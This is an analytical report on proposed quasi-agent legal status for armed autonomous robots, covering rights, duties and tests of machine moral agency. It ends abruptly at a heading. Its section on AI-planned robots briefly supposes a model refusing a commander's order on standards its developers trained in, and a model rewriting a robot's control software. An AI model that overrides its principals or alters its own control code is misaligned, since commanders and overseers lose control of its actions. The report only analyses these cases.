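# Quasi-agent status for armed autonomous robots: what it presupposes and which rights and duties it could carry

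## The proposal and the concepts needed to judge it

An armed autonomous robot is a machine that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. One proposal is to give such a machine quasi-agent status, meaning that the law would treat it as an agent for some purposes only, much as it treats a child. The idea reached the military debate in December 2008, when three researchers at California Polytechnic State University completed *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study of robot ethics for the US Office of Naval Research. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) wrote that as robots approach human performance, the law might well treat them as quasi-agents or quasi-persons, "enjoying only partial rights and duties".

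Lin and colleagues think this development is likely, and later call it reasonable to expect, but they never argue that a legislature should bring it about. Anyone who wants to turn their forecast into a rule has to supply the reasons.

They also do not say how advanced a robot would have to be to qualify for the status. They define a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts, and autonomy as the capacity to operate for extended periods without external control once someone has activated the machine. Neither definition requires a sophisticated mind. The Navy's Phalanx gun, a last defence against incoming missiles, already seemed to them to make attack decisions without human approval, but they do not propose the status for it.

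### From product to quasi-agent

Lin and colleagues start from a practical problem, which is that someone has to answer for what a robot does outside its programming. They first apply product liability law, on the assumption that a robot is an artefact like a toaster or a car. If a toy robot fires small plastic missiles and children choke on them, the parents sue the manufacturer for compensation. If someone builds a robot with a bomb inside and it kills people in the street, the state prosecutes the builder. A court does not need a view about the robot's intentions, consciousness or moral agency in either case.

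Product law can also handle fairly complicated cases. A manufacturer is negligent if it knew of a danger and failed to warn, or failed to take proper care against a danger it should have foreseen. Courts can divide responsibility, finding one party 10% responsible for a harm and another 90%. With a robot, the shares might go to the people behind a poor object-recognition algorithm, a bad camera and a weak battery, and to the owner who gave the instructions. But if a robot learns to act in ways its designers never intended, it becomes hard to say which risks they should have foreseen. Lin and colleagues call for industry standards of proper care and then turn to other parts of the law, without concluding that product law fails here.

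They next turn to how the law treats people who lack full legal capacity, mainly minors. A minor can make contracts only through a parent or guardian, and in that respect is less than a full legal person. Yet killing a child is murder, just as killing an adult is, and children have many protections that adults lack. Lin and colleagues therefore call children a type of quasi-person, or legal quasi-agent. People with permanent mental impairments can be in a similar position, and even an ordinary adult can plead diminished responsibility after temporary insanity or being drugged against their will. Lin and colleagues argue that some robots may come to have the same intermediate status, since some aspects of legal agency can apply to those who lack full personhood or full responsibility.

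This argument succeeds as a claim about what the law can do, since legal systems have assigned rights and duties piecemeal for centuries. It is much weaker as a claim about robots, because it leaves open whether a robot resembles a child in the respects that led the law to protect children, which needs to be tested separately.

The last step is the law of agency, which governs how one party acts for another. When an athlete's agent negotiates and signs a contract with a club, the contract binds the athlete as if the athlete had signed it, unless the athlete can prove misconduct by the agent. Lin and colleagues find the application to robots inviting. A robot would act on behalf of whoever gave it permission to act, and that person would be legally responsible for its actions. They suggest that a statute might make this explicit, as long as it does not burden owners so heavily that nobody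 adopts robots, or shield manufacturers whose designs are poor.

This fits poorly with the comparison with children. Childhood is a status that carries protections and incapacities for the child, whereas agency is a relation whose main effect here is to assign the consequences of an act to somebody else. An athlete's agent is also already a legal person, with duties to the client, before any contract is proposed. A robot has no such prior status, and may not need one to do an agent's work. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo discusses Andrew Katz's comparison of software agents to slaves in ancient Rome. On Katz's account, the slave had no rights or duties but could make decisions that changed the master's legal position. Pagallo warns that Roman law was more complex than this and that the analogy needs caution. Still, the example shows that delegation to a robot does not by itself require "partial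 rights and duties".

The 2008 study uses the word "agent" in three senses. It can mean anything with the capacity to act in the world, which includes every robot. It can also mean a representative, such as an athlete's agent, or a moral agent, whom others may blame. A reader who confuses these senses will conclude that a robot is responsible because it acts, without having seen an argument for that conclusion.

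### Asaro's part in the idea

Lin and colleagues credit the term "quasi-persons" to the philosopher Peter Asaro's paper *Robots and Responsibility from a Legal Perspective*, which comes from a workshop on robot ethics held in Rome on 14 April 2007. They also thank Asaro for his contribution to their discussion of law and responsibility. In a passage that Pagallo quotes, Asaro argues that the law already offers a system for understanding agency and responsibility, so work on robot ethics can begin before philosophers settle which moral theory is right or what moral agency is.

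Asaro gives more of the reasons for the same argument in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, first published in December 2006. He writes that there is no generally accepted moral theory and only a few generally accepted moral norms, whereas courts do a fairly good job of settling who is responsible. He expects legal requirements to be the first thing that compels engineers to build ethical robots. Legal theory also has ways to distribute responsibility across what he calls socio-technical systems, meaning the people and machines that together produce a result.

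Asaro's essay also makes the comparison with children, but as part of a proposal to treat moral agency as a continuum. He rejects the assumption that everything that acts is either a full moral agent or not a moral agent at all. Near the bottom of the continuum are robots that make decisions with moral weight but do not recognise it, such as a system that overrides a pilot's unsafe command. Further up are robots designed with some ethical reasoning, and above those are robots that can learn new ethical lessons. Full moral agency might require more, perhaps consciousness, the ability to feel pain, or reflection on one's own moral judgements. Children are his example of a position between the extremes, because they cannot sign contracts or buy alcohol and do not bear full responsibility for what they do. He calls such cases "quasi-moral agents".

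Lin and colleagues make this comparison under the heading of *legal* quasi-agents, whereas Asaro's essay uses it to make a point about *moral* agency. Asaro explicitly distinguishes moral from legal responsibility. But his continuum is a scale of moral capacities, while the tools he recommends are legal, so a reader can easily assume that a robot's place on the scale determines its legal status. Moral and legal terms are also hard to separate. A decade later, Asaro's *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* described the legal terms "liability" and "culpability" as closely tied to their moral counterpart, responsibility.

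He warned from the start that his comparison of robots with children could be misused. In the earlier essay, he wrote that people would be greatly tempted to assign moral agency to robots too soon, and that this might let humans avoid responsibility for what they do through robots. He also thought that the development of robotic soldiers was the work most likely to bring robot ethics to public attention.

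### What the forecast leaves open

Lin and colleagues name no right or duty that a quasi-agent robot would have, though two of their later examples come close. In one, a commander orders a robot to attack a house known to harbour insurgents, and the robot refuses because its sensors detect many children inside. In the other, a civilian threatens to destroy a robot, and the question is whether it should be able to defend itself. A lawyer might describe these as a duty to spare civilians and a right of self-defence. Lin and colleagues describe them as choices about programming and military order, and their case for self-defence rests largely on the price of the taxpayer-funded machine. Thirty pages after the forecast of partial rights, they remark that they have not yet discussed giving rights to robots.

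They also do not say whether the status is moral or only legal. Most of the evidence favours the legal reading. They speak of what robots may become "in the view of the law", and their opening definitions set aside personhood and moral responsibility, as distinct from legal responsibility. They call the robot of their day a tool, morally no different from a hammer or a rifle, and they want its goals to remain those of its commander, which they call "slave morality". Other passages favour the moral reading. In one, they suggest that robots with greater autonomy might be quasi-persons "if not full moral agents", as if quasi-personhood were a step below full moral agency. In the next sentence, they cite the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that machines will claim to be conscious by 2029.

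The legal reading is the better one, because it makes sense of more of the text. It also exposes how little the proposal contains. A legal status is nothing over and above the rights, duties and powers that come with it, so a status with none specified is a label awaiting a content. The omission matters most for responsibility. In a version of the study published a year later, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009), in *Robots in War*, included "even the machine itself" among those on whom responsibility for unlawful harm might fall. A machine that is to answer for a breach must first have a duty to breach. (Whether anyone could punish it is a further problem, and one that they acknowledge.)

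### Moral status and legal status

Four concepts are enough to separate the moral questions from the legal ones. A moral agent is a being that can act on moral reasons and that others can rightly praise or blame. A driver who scrapes a parked car when nobody is watching and wonders whether to leave a note is a moral agent, whatever the driver decides. A being has moral standing, and is what philosophers call a moral patient, if it counts morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. A cat has moral standing and a sofa doesn't, so someone who sets fire to a sofa wrongs at most its owner. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2011), a reprint of a paper by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, draws the same contrast by defining moral agents as the possible sources of moral action and moral patients as those on its receiving end. Being a source requires less than being open to blame,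 so a machine might be a source of moral action without being open to blame for it.

A legal person is an entity that the law recognises as a holder of rights and duties. For example, a company that runs a supermarket owns its shops, owes its staff their wages and can go to court over either. According to Kurki's *Legal Personhood*, legal persons are usually understood to hold rights "and/or" duties, which leaves room for a legal person with only duties or only rights.

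Legal standing has two senses, which are often confused. In the broad sense, which this report uses unless it states otherwise, having legal standing means being a subject of law and not merely an object. A cyclist is a subject and can be sued, while a bicycle is an object and cannot, as Robohub's *Law-abiding robots* explains. The legal scholar Nesteruk, in *Persons, Property, and the Corporation*, distinguishes persons, who act, from property, which others act upon. Autonomous robots complicate this distinction because they are property that acts.

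In the narrow sense, legal standing is the right to bring a particular case in court. A tenant whose landlord will not repair the heating can sue, but a neighbour who is merely indignant on the tenant's behalf usually cannot, although the neighbour is also a subject of law. The two senses also differ for infants. A newborn acquires rights at birth, with no intention or action on its part, as the European research network FIDIS points out, but somebody else must go to court to enforce them. FIDIS adds that any non-human legal subject would also need a representative, so a human would have to speak for a robot in court.

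None of these statuses guarantees another. A newborn has moral standing and is a legal person, but is not yet a moral agent. A dog has moral standing, but most legal systems class it as property. A company is a legal person, but few people think that anyone can wrong it for its own sake, as they can wrong a dog. Enslaved people were moral agents and moral patients like anyone else, but *Who are Law's Persons?* records that American law denied them many of the rights of persons while still holding them responsible for their crimes. Partial legal personhood gave them the burdens of the status without the benefits, so a proposal for "partial rights and duties" does not by itself imply a balance between the two.

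It helps to ask what the status is for. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2023) distinguishes several contexts in which the question of legal personhood arises. One concerns whether an AI system has ultimate value and so deserves some of the protections that a human child enjoys. Another concerns whether the system could be liable for what it does, in criminal law or in tort, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. A self-driving car or a security robot can raise the question of liability without raising the question of ultimate value. Lin and colleagues arrived at quasi-agency by considering liability, but then used the comparison of a child, whose legal position is based at least as much on protection.

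### What a right consists of

The word "right" is as ambiguous as "agent". In two articles, published in 1913 and 1917, the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld distinguished four legal positions that the word covers, each paired with a position held by another party. Lawyers still use his scheme. A soldier guarding the gate of a military base can illustrate all four positions.

A *claim* is a right in the strict sense, and it always consists in somebody else's *duty*. The guard's claim against a visitor that the visitor not hit him is the same thing as the visitor's duty to the guard not to hit him. The guard also has a duty to the army to stay at his post, and the army has the matching claim that he stay.

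Suppose now that enemy soldiers attack the gate during a war. The guard may shoot at them. This is a *privilege*, meaning that he has no duty to the attackers to hold his fire and they have no claim that he should. But they have no duty to let him hit them, and under the laws of war they may shoot back. Privileges can therefore conflict in a way that claims cannot. A soldier's "right to kill" in combat is a privilege.

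The guard also has a *power*, meaning that he can change another person's legal position by his own act. His commander has authorised him to admit visitors, so when he issues a pass to a delivery driver, he ends her duty to stay out. Hohfeld called the driver's position a "liability", by which he meant that the guard can change her legal position, not that she must pay damages.

Finally, the guard may have an *immunity*. If base regulations allow only his own chain of command to relieve him, an officer visiting from another unit cannot end his duty to stay by telling him to go home. Hohfeld called the officer's lack of this power a disability.

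In these terms, minors have strong claims, above all the claim not to be killed or injured, but they lack certain powers, including the ordinary adult power to bind themselves by contract. "Partial rights" in their case means full claims with reduced powers. For a robot, it could instead mean a power to bind its owner and no claims at all.

The scheme also helps identify cases where people behave as if a right existed when it does not. If an armed robot replaces the guard at the gate, a visitor still has a duty not to smash it, but owes that duty to the state, which owns the machine. The visitor behaves as before, but the holder of the claim is now the state instead of the guard. Anyone who proposes a right for a robot should be able to say which of the four positions it is, who holds the corresponding position, and why the right belongs to the robot rather than its owner.

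### The starting point in current law

Current law treats an armed robot as a weapon. Under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, a state party that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm belong to the parties to the conflict and to the people who plan, order and carry out attacks. Like the rifle in the guard's hands, the robot is an object of law and holds none of Hohfeld's four positions. Quasi-agent status would change that for at least one purpose, so it is justified only if it meets at least one need that the law of weapons, products and command does not already meet.

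An assessor of the proposal should first ask what kind of agent the robot is, since nobody can fit a status to an entity whose capacities are unknown. The next question is whether the status assumes that the robot has moral standing, as the comparison with children may suggest. If the robot has none, which rights could it still hold, and for whose benefit? If it is not a moral agent, which duties could it have, and what would it mean for a machine to be under a duty? The assessor must then ask what anyone can do when the robot breaches a duty, because a duty without consequences would do little for the people it should protect. Another question is whether the new status would relieve the commanders, operators, manufacturers and states that now answer for the robot of any responsibility. The assessor should choose a legal form, whether that of a weapon, a product, a representative, a company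 or something new, only after answering these questions.

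## Establishing what kind of agent the robot is

Roboticists and philosophers mean different things by "autonomous", as Hakli and Mäkelä explain in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016). Roboticists mean the ability to perceive the surroundings, learn from experience and act without an external operator. Philosophers mean self-government, which includes some control over one's own values and desires, and only self-government bears on moral responsibility. This division is too coarse for an armed robot, because a machine can do much more than run without an operator and still fall far short of self-government. An assessor should look separately for evidence of four abilities.

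### Four abilities that share one name

A machine *runs unattended* if nobody directs it while it works, which is roughly what Lin and colleagues meant by autonomy in 2008. It *chooses means to a fixed goal* if somebody else sets the goal and the machine decides how to reach it, as a self-driving car does when it picks a route. It *revises goals* if it can drop or replace a goal that its makers or users gave it. It *governs itself by moral reasons* if it can recognise what morality requires and act on that recognition.

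Even a machine as simple as a landmine can operate unattended. In *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots* (2012), the computer scientist Thomas Hellström points out that a mine fits a widely cited definition of an autonomous agent, because it senses its environment and acts on it, and its explosion affects what it will sense in future. A thermostat fits the definition too. But a mine has only one action, one trigger and one rule connecting them, so it cannot choose between means and has no goal it could revise.

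A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until there is a target, then dives on it. With many types, a human operator approves the target. A munition that hunts radar transmitters without such approval runs unattended throughout its flight. It also chooses means, since its software determines where to search, which transmitter to attack and when to dive. Its goal of destroying radars of a listed type stays fixed, although it may turn from one radar towards another, which can look like a change of mind. Its software takes no account of a hospital beside the radar unless somebody has programmed it to.

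Suppose an armed ground robot gets its plans from a large AI model of the kind available in 2026. The commander gives an order in ordinary language, such as "Secure that hill", Hellström's example of what soldiers might one day say to robots. The model breaks the order into steps, sends the robot along a route and makes a new plan when it finds the bridge is down. It therefore chooses from a far wider range of means than the munition does. It also has to set intermediate goals that nobody stated, such as reaching the ford before dark. The model may also refuse the order. Whether a refusal counts as revising a goal depends on where the standard for refusing came from. If developers trained the model to reject certain orders, the refusal serves one of their goals at the expense of the commander's.

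| | Runs unattended | Chooses means to a fixed goal | Revises goals | Governs itself by moral reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Yes | No | No | No |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition | Yes, during its flight | Yes, within a narrow range | No | No |
| Robot planned by an AI model | Yes | Yes, within a wide range | Intermediate goals; others in dispute | Not established |

The entries people will contest are those for the AI-planned robot. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) place AI systems near the bottom of a spectrum from basic machine autonomy to the full autonomy of some mature humans. A fully autonomous agent has values of its own, can examine and change them, and has a decent range of options. The three authors borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck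 in a pit who makes choices but does not direct his own life, because he can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later.

Formosa and colleagues rest part of their case on the claim that language models are purely reactive and unable to adapt to new contexts. That claim is out of date, since AI agents in 2026 routinely change a plan in response to what happens along the way. The point about values does not depend on it. Developers fix a model's values from outside, through training data and feedback, and Formosa and colleagues compare the result to a person whose upbringing was severely oppressive.

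### What the main tests measure

Philosophers have proposed several tests for artificial agents, and the same robot can pass one and fail another because the tests measure different things. Perhaps the best known is James Moor's classification in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), which sorts machines by how ethics enters into what they do. An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions do good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time, and a landmine also qualifies. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical precautions built into its design, like a cash machine that checks the balance and pays out the right amount. The Navy's Phalanx gun is an implicit ethical agent. According to Hellström, its automatic fire is limited to a "kill box", an area that civilians may not enter. This boundary protects civilians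 without requiring the gun to distinguish them from combatants.

An *explicit ethical agent* can identify the ethically relevant facts in many kinds of situation, work out what to do and find a reasonable answer when principles conflict. A *full ethical agent* can do all this and also has consciousness, intentionality (roughly, thoughts that are about something) and free will. The standard example is a normal adult human. In 2009 Moor considered even a sophisticated explicit ethical agent futuristic, but thought research should aim for one.

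The roboticist Ronald Arkin has designed an ethics module for armed robots. It would permit an attack only on a legitimate target and only for some military advantage, and it would limit unnecessary suffering and keep the means proportionate to the purpose. If the module only checks targets against a list, the robot is still an implicit agent in this scheme, however long the list. To be an explicit agent, it would have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage in situations its designers had not foreseen. Moor suggests testing for this by comparing the robot's decisions with those of humans or by having the robot justify its own. He prefers justifications because humans disagree so much about ethics. That preference looks doubtful for language models, since a model can write a persuasive justification for an action that some other process produced.

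*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) sets a different test, which does not require ethical reasoning. An agent needs *interactivity*, meaning it changes state in response to a stimulus; *autonomy*, meaning it can also change state without one; and *adaptability*, meaning it can change the rules by which it changes state. A simple pressure mine, which Hellström counts as fully autonomous, is interactive but not autonomous in this sense, because it does nothing until someone steps on it. A mine with a self-destruct timer would be autonomous but not adaptable. A robot that learns from its missions could meet all three conditions.

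The result also depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to describe. A soldier who sees only a robot's movements may think it changes its rules, while an engineer who can read the software may see that it follows one fixed rule for updating the others. An assessor who uses this test has to state the level, because two people using different levels can give opposite answers about the same robot and both be right.

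Floridi and Sanders call an artificial agent morally good if all its actions respect a certain threshold, and evil if any action violates it. A targeting system with a numerical limit on expected civilian deaths would therefore be evil if it exceeded the limit once. They separate *accountability* from *responsibility*, so calling the system evil does not amount to blaming it. An agent is accountable for a harm if it is the source of that harm, and responsible only if it also had the right intentional states. In law, however, "accountable" usually means that someone must answer for what happened, so a drafter who takes the word from this paper may claim far more than its argument supports.

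Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, makes a bolder claim based on three requirements. The robot must be significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators. Observers must be unable to explain its behaviour without ascribing to it some "intention" to do good or harm. Its behaviour must also show that it understands its responsibility to some other moral agent. In a later version of the paper, Sullins explains that he means autonomy in the engineering sense, which is not enough by itself because bacteria and computer viruses also have it.

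The other two requirements are easier to meet than they sound, because the robot's intentions and beliefs need only be apparent. A robot nurse would qualify if people could make sense of its behaviour only by supposing that it "believes" it has a duty to its patients. An armed sentry robot might qualify on the same grounds. It fires without an operator, seems to act deliberately and fills the role of a guard, so soldiers may find it natural to say that it is protecting them. Sullins holds that a robot that meets all three requirements has moral rights and responsibilities, whether or not it is a person. But the way people find it convenient to explain a machine is a weak basis for assigning these. Moor observes that people explain word processors in the same way, saying that the program believes they have misspelled a word.

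Hellström's own measure is better suited to comparing weapons. He defines *autonomous power* as "the amount and level of actions, interactions and decisions" that an agent can perform on its own. A landmine scores low although it is fully autonomous. A Tomahawk cruise missile scores higher because it navigates by matching radar and camera readings to stored maps and images. Phalanx scores higher still, as does Samsung's SGR-1, a stationary sentry gun for the Korean Demilitarized Zone that can fire without an operator in its automatic mode. Hellström admits that he placed them by intuition. He plots lethality separately, which is useful because a nuclear bomb is extremely lethal but has almost no autonomous power.

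Hellström then proposes that people become more inclined to hold a robot morally responsible as its autonomous power increases. He cites an experiment by Kim and Hinds (2006) in which people blamed a delivery robot more for errors when it decided by itself whether to continue than when it asked a human for confirmation. Hellström notes that an inclination to blame robots does not justify blaming them. Assessors should therefore treat a high score as a sign that soldiers and investigators may blame the machine too readily.

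In *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn (2024) places artificial systems between artefacts and humans. She grades agents by intelligence and by autonomy in the technical sense, and argues that even a chess program is a modest kind of agent. It pursues an objective by suitable means, can easily beat its programmers, and makes moves they cannot predict. A *functional moral agent* does something comparable with moral information by recognising the morally relevant aspects of a situation as such and applying the right norm to them. It does more than Kant's prudent merchant, who is honest only because honesty pays, but it does not act out of duty, as a human can.

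Misselhorn thinks that a functional agent is an agent only because humans interpret it as one. In her view, a chatbot that offers help to people in mental crisis would no longer be a moral agent if it kept running after human extinction, whereas the last human alive still would be. She also denies that functional moral agents are responsible for what they do, and regards agency without responsibility as the central mark of AI systems. Her account is probably the most useful one for assessing quasi-agent status, because it allows that a robot processes moral information while leaving blame with humans.

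Theorists of international relations have a more demanding concept, the *synthetic moral agent*. They already treat states as agents that can deliberate, review their own conduct and answer for an unjust war, although a state as such feels nothing. If a state does not need consciousness to be a moral agent, a machine may not need it either. A machine would need *reflexive autonomy*, the ability to evaluate and revise the code its programmers wrote and to act on reasons of its own. An AI model with access to a robot's control software could already rewrite that code. It would be harder to show that the model made the change because of its own assessment of what it ought to do, and not because its training or instructions favoured the change.

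### Whether an engineered machine can have reasons of its own

According to one argument, a robot could never be a moral agent. Selmer Bringsjord's laboratory programmed a robot called PERI either to hold a globe or to drop it, with dropping the globe representing a wrong act. As Sullins reports the argument, the program alone determined what PERI did, and adding a random element would only have made the outcome random, so PERI could not be a moral agent. Sullins replies that culture, education and brain chemistry shape human beings, so the argument would also rule out people as moral agents.

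Hakli and Mäkelä's argument avoids this reply. They grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could one day build every capacity that moral agency requires, including consciousness, emotions and critical reflection on values, but they object to how the robot would acquire them. They use an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean hires brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's, and afterwards Beth loves her work and endorses her new life whenever she reflects on it. Ann and Beth now have the same relevant psychology, but only Ann is autonomous. If that is right, autonomy depends partly on an agent's history.

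Hakli and Mäkelä apply this argument to robots. A robot needs some objective before it will do anything, even learn. In reinforcement learning, for instance, designers supply a reward function, a score that the system learns to increase. The robot did not choose this objective and cannot get rid of it. The objective also guides its later learning, so unpredictable behaviour does not make its values its own. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that the robot is not responsible for actions rooted in such objectives. They contrast it with a man who becomes a mercenary because of his tyrannical father, but begins to doubt what he is doing and ends up as a peace activist.

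The weak point is the claim that the robot cannot get rid of its objective. Humans are also born with drives they did not choose. It makes no difference that these drives came from evolution rather than an engineer, because Hakli and Mäkelä accept that a compelled value need not come from another agent. So the difference must be that the mercenary could later give up the values of his upbringing. Whether a machine could do the same depends on the machine, and somebody having built it does not settle the question. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, considers the related question of whether responsible agents must have a certain kind of history or must only lack a certain kind, and tests it on a fully formed agent that has just come into existence. On the second, more lenient view, a new robot would not be ruled out merely because it has no past, though the way it got its values could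 still count against it.

Hakli and Mäkelä's argument is stronger for weapons than for robots in general. No army wants a weapon that can discard its objectives, and a sensible procurement contract would require that it cannot. The better a robot meets that requirement, the less it resembles the mercenary who changed his mind. In a later paper, *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they add that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partially responsible either. That would rule out giving a robot a small share of moral blame, but it does not rule out legal duties that rest on some other basis.

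### Whether moral reasons require experience

Other critics object to what a machine lacks now, whatever its history. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that an entity that has never felt anything cannot understand what it means to hurt someone. On Véliz's view, if a robot carries a woman's heavy shopping, the strain on her arms is not its reason for helping, because nothing matters to it. It follows an instruction instead, and instructions fail in unexpected cases. A robot instructed not to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children, and each exception a programmer adds will miss some further case. Véliz therefore rejects Moor's distinction between explicit and full ethical agents, arguing that an agent that could really identify ethical problems and respond well to them would have to be sentient, meaning at least able to feel pleasure and pain.

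Some of Véliz's evidence comes from an earlier generation of software. She writes that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons, but people now routinely change a language model's answers by arguing with it. This does not refute her main claim, since a system can respond to an argument without caring about anything the argument mentions. But it makes the claim much harder to test, because responding to reasons no longer reliably distinguishes people from machines.

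Functionalists reply that what matters is what a mental state does, and that it can do this without being felt. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) gives a careful version of this argument, with demanding criteria for moral agency. A moral agent must be capable of intentional action, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding. Semler argues that none of these requires phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience. A traveller's belief that Switzerland is a country can lead her to pack her passport, though having that belief does not feel like anything. Someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing. If beliefs, desires and intentions can all function without feeling, an entity without feelings could act intentionally.

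Moral concepts are harder to attribute to a machine without consciousness, because a concept such as pain seems tied to experience. Semler requires that an agent with moral concepts be able to recombine them in new thoughts and distinguish moral norms from mere conventions, as well as use the words correctly. Semler does not claim that existing AI systems meet this standard. The argument establishes at most that an agent without consciousness is possible, so a manufacturer cannot cite it as evidence about a particular robot. Véliz has not shown that a machine without feelings could never track moral reasons as reliably as a person does. An assessor need not settle the dispute, because it affects the result only if a present-day robot is first shown to meet the functionalist's own criteria.

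### From running unattended to moral autonomy

The most common error in this field is to infer that a robot governs itself by moral reasons from the fact that it runs unattended. Hardly anyone states this inference outright. It is usually implied by word choice, as when a technical annex calls the robot "autonomous" because no operator approves its shots, and a later clause treats it as an autonomous decision-maker that can answer for them. "Selects", "decides" and "judges" also bring in human concepts that have no counterpart in the machine. Véliz quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who compares such words to Trojan horses for this reason.

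A draft clause might read, "Because the system selects its own targets, it shall bear responsibility for their selection." The premise is that no human is involved when the target is selected, but the conclusion requires the system to be able to understand why some targets are forbidden. Replacing the robot with a landmine tests the inference. No human approves the mine's victim either, so if the clause looks absurd when applied to a mine, operating unattended is not enough to support it. Replacing the mine with a loitering munition similarly tests whether choosing means is enough.

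The error can also affect how people interpret evidence. A developer may report hours of operation without intervention, a high rate of correct target identification, or success on missions that engineers had not rehearsed. These figures are relevant to whether the weapon is safe to use, and they may show skill in choosing means, but they do not show that the robot avoided civilians because harming them is wrong. A drafter who uses a scale of autonomy levels makes the same mistake by attaching more duties to the robot at each level, since a longer mission does not require a greater capacity for moral judgment.

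### Systems in use in 2026

Weapons such as Phalanx and the SGR-1 run unattended in their automatic modes and choose, within narrow limits, how to pursue their goals. In Moor's terms, they are ethical impact agents, and also implicit ethical agents if their designers or users have built in safeguards. Nothing about them suggests that they revise their goals or act on moral reasons.

Robots that rely on large AI models are harder to classify. The models can plan long tasks, set intermediate goals, discuss the laws of war and refuse orders. Moor expected some of these abilities in explicit ethical agents, and a robot that applied the right norms reliably in the field could count as a functional moral agent in Misselhorn's sense. Answering a question about proportionality well in conversation is weak evidence that a robot could do this, because under fire it has to recognise the relevant facts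 through its sensors before it can apply any norm. No system in use in 2026 has been shown to govern itself by moral reasons, so anyone who proposes quasi-agent status for one has to argue for it without assuming that the system is a moral agent.

A developer who claims more for a particular robot should have to support the claim with evidence. Evaluators could change a single morally relevant fact, such as whether the figure beside a vehicle is a wounded soldier or an active fighter, and see whether the robot's conduct changes with it in settings unlike its training. They could also test whether the robot abandons an objective its training favoured when there are strong reasons against it. Passing these tests would not settle whether the robot should be making the decision. Semler, in *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (2025), argues that humans would have grounds to keep certain decisions for themselves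 even if non-conscious machines met all the standard criteria for moral agency.

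## Whether the status presupposes moral standing

A critic can object that giving a robot legal rights or duties, as quasi-agent status would, seems to assume without argument that the robot is someone, because a right or a duty must belong to someone. Nobody has shown that an armed robot can act on moral reasons, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine could ever feel anything.

### The presupposition argument

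In full, the objection runs as follows:

1. Only something that others can wrong can have rights.
2. Only something that can answer for its acts can have duties.
3. Quasi-agent status gives an armed robot some rights and some duties.
4. So the status fits the robot only if others can wrong it and it can answer for its acts.
5. Whether either of these is true of an armed robot is the very point in dispute.
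6. So anyone who grants the status without further argument assumes what they had to show.

Limiting the robot's rights and duties does not solve the problem, because a robot with even one right is still a right-holder.

The argument leaves open whether robots have moral standing. Someone who accepts all six steps can still argue that a particular robot feels pain or reasons morally, and then grant it the status without begging the question. But if the argument is sound, granting the status commits one to a view about the robot, so nobody can present it as a cautious halfway measure.

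The argument is weak because "rights" and "duties" can be moral or legal. Premise 1 is close to a definition if the rights are moral, since to violate a moral right is to wrong whoever holds it, but it is false if they are legal. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, the legal scholar Solum (1992) notes that Roman temples and medieval church buildings had legal rights, and that an appellate court in a twentieth-century Indian case appointed counsel for a family idol in a dispute over its custody. Premise 2 has a similar problem, because an admiralty court can find a ship "guilty". The jurist John Chipman Gray wondered what point there could be in placing a duty on a thing that can neither understand the law nor act on it. Solum answers that if a tree were liable for the damage its falling branches cause, somebody would have a reason to get it trimmed.

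The ambiguity does not refute the argument. A legislature can give rights to a ship, but it needs a reason to give them to a robot, and some reasons reintroduce the moral premises.

### Three readings of the status

On a *moral* reading, the status recognizes that the robot is already, to some degree, a moral agent or a moral patient. Sullins's view that a suitably autonomous robot has moral rights and responsibilities would support such a status. The presupposition argument applies in full to this reading, because making it a crime to smash a robot cannot make it true that smashing the robot wrongs it.

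On a *protective* reading, the law creates legal claims for the robot's own sake, as it does for animals when it forbids cruelty. For example, a statute might forbid commanders to send a robot on a mission it will not survive, because of the loss to the robot rather than the cost of replacing it. Parliament could pass such a statute whatever the robot was like, so the status can exist without moral standing, but it would be a good idea only if the robot had moral standing. *Robots with Moral Status?* (DeGrazia 2022) argues that only a being with a "sake" can have moral status, and explains a sake in terms of interests. On this account, a being has moral status if it has interests and moral agents have obligations about how they treat it that respond to those interests. If a robot has no interests, a rule made for its sake protects nothing. The reason for the law, rather than its wording,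 therefore presupposes moral standing, and only where the law grants rights, because nobody imposes a duty on an animal for the animal's sake.

On an *instrumental* reading, the law gives the robot a legal position because doing so is useful to other people. For instance, a statute might let a robot hold an insurance policy in its own name, so that survivors of a mistaken attack could claim against the policy without first proving which contractor was at fault. The robot does not need to feel, care or understand, but it must be able to play its part, which may only mean being identifiable. The arrangement must also help the survivors more than existing law does.

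Giving an entity a legal right does not show whether the right is meant to protect that entity or someone else. Solum cites Christopher Stone, who wrote about legal rights for trees, as observing that the law may make one entity a person in order to give rights to another. For example, treating a foetus as a person might allow its parents to sue over an injury to it.

### Robillard's dilemma

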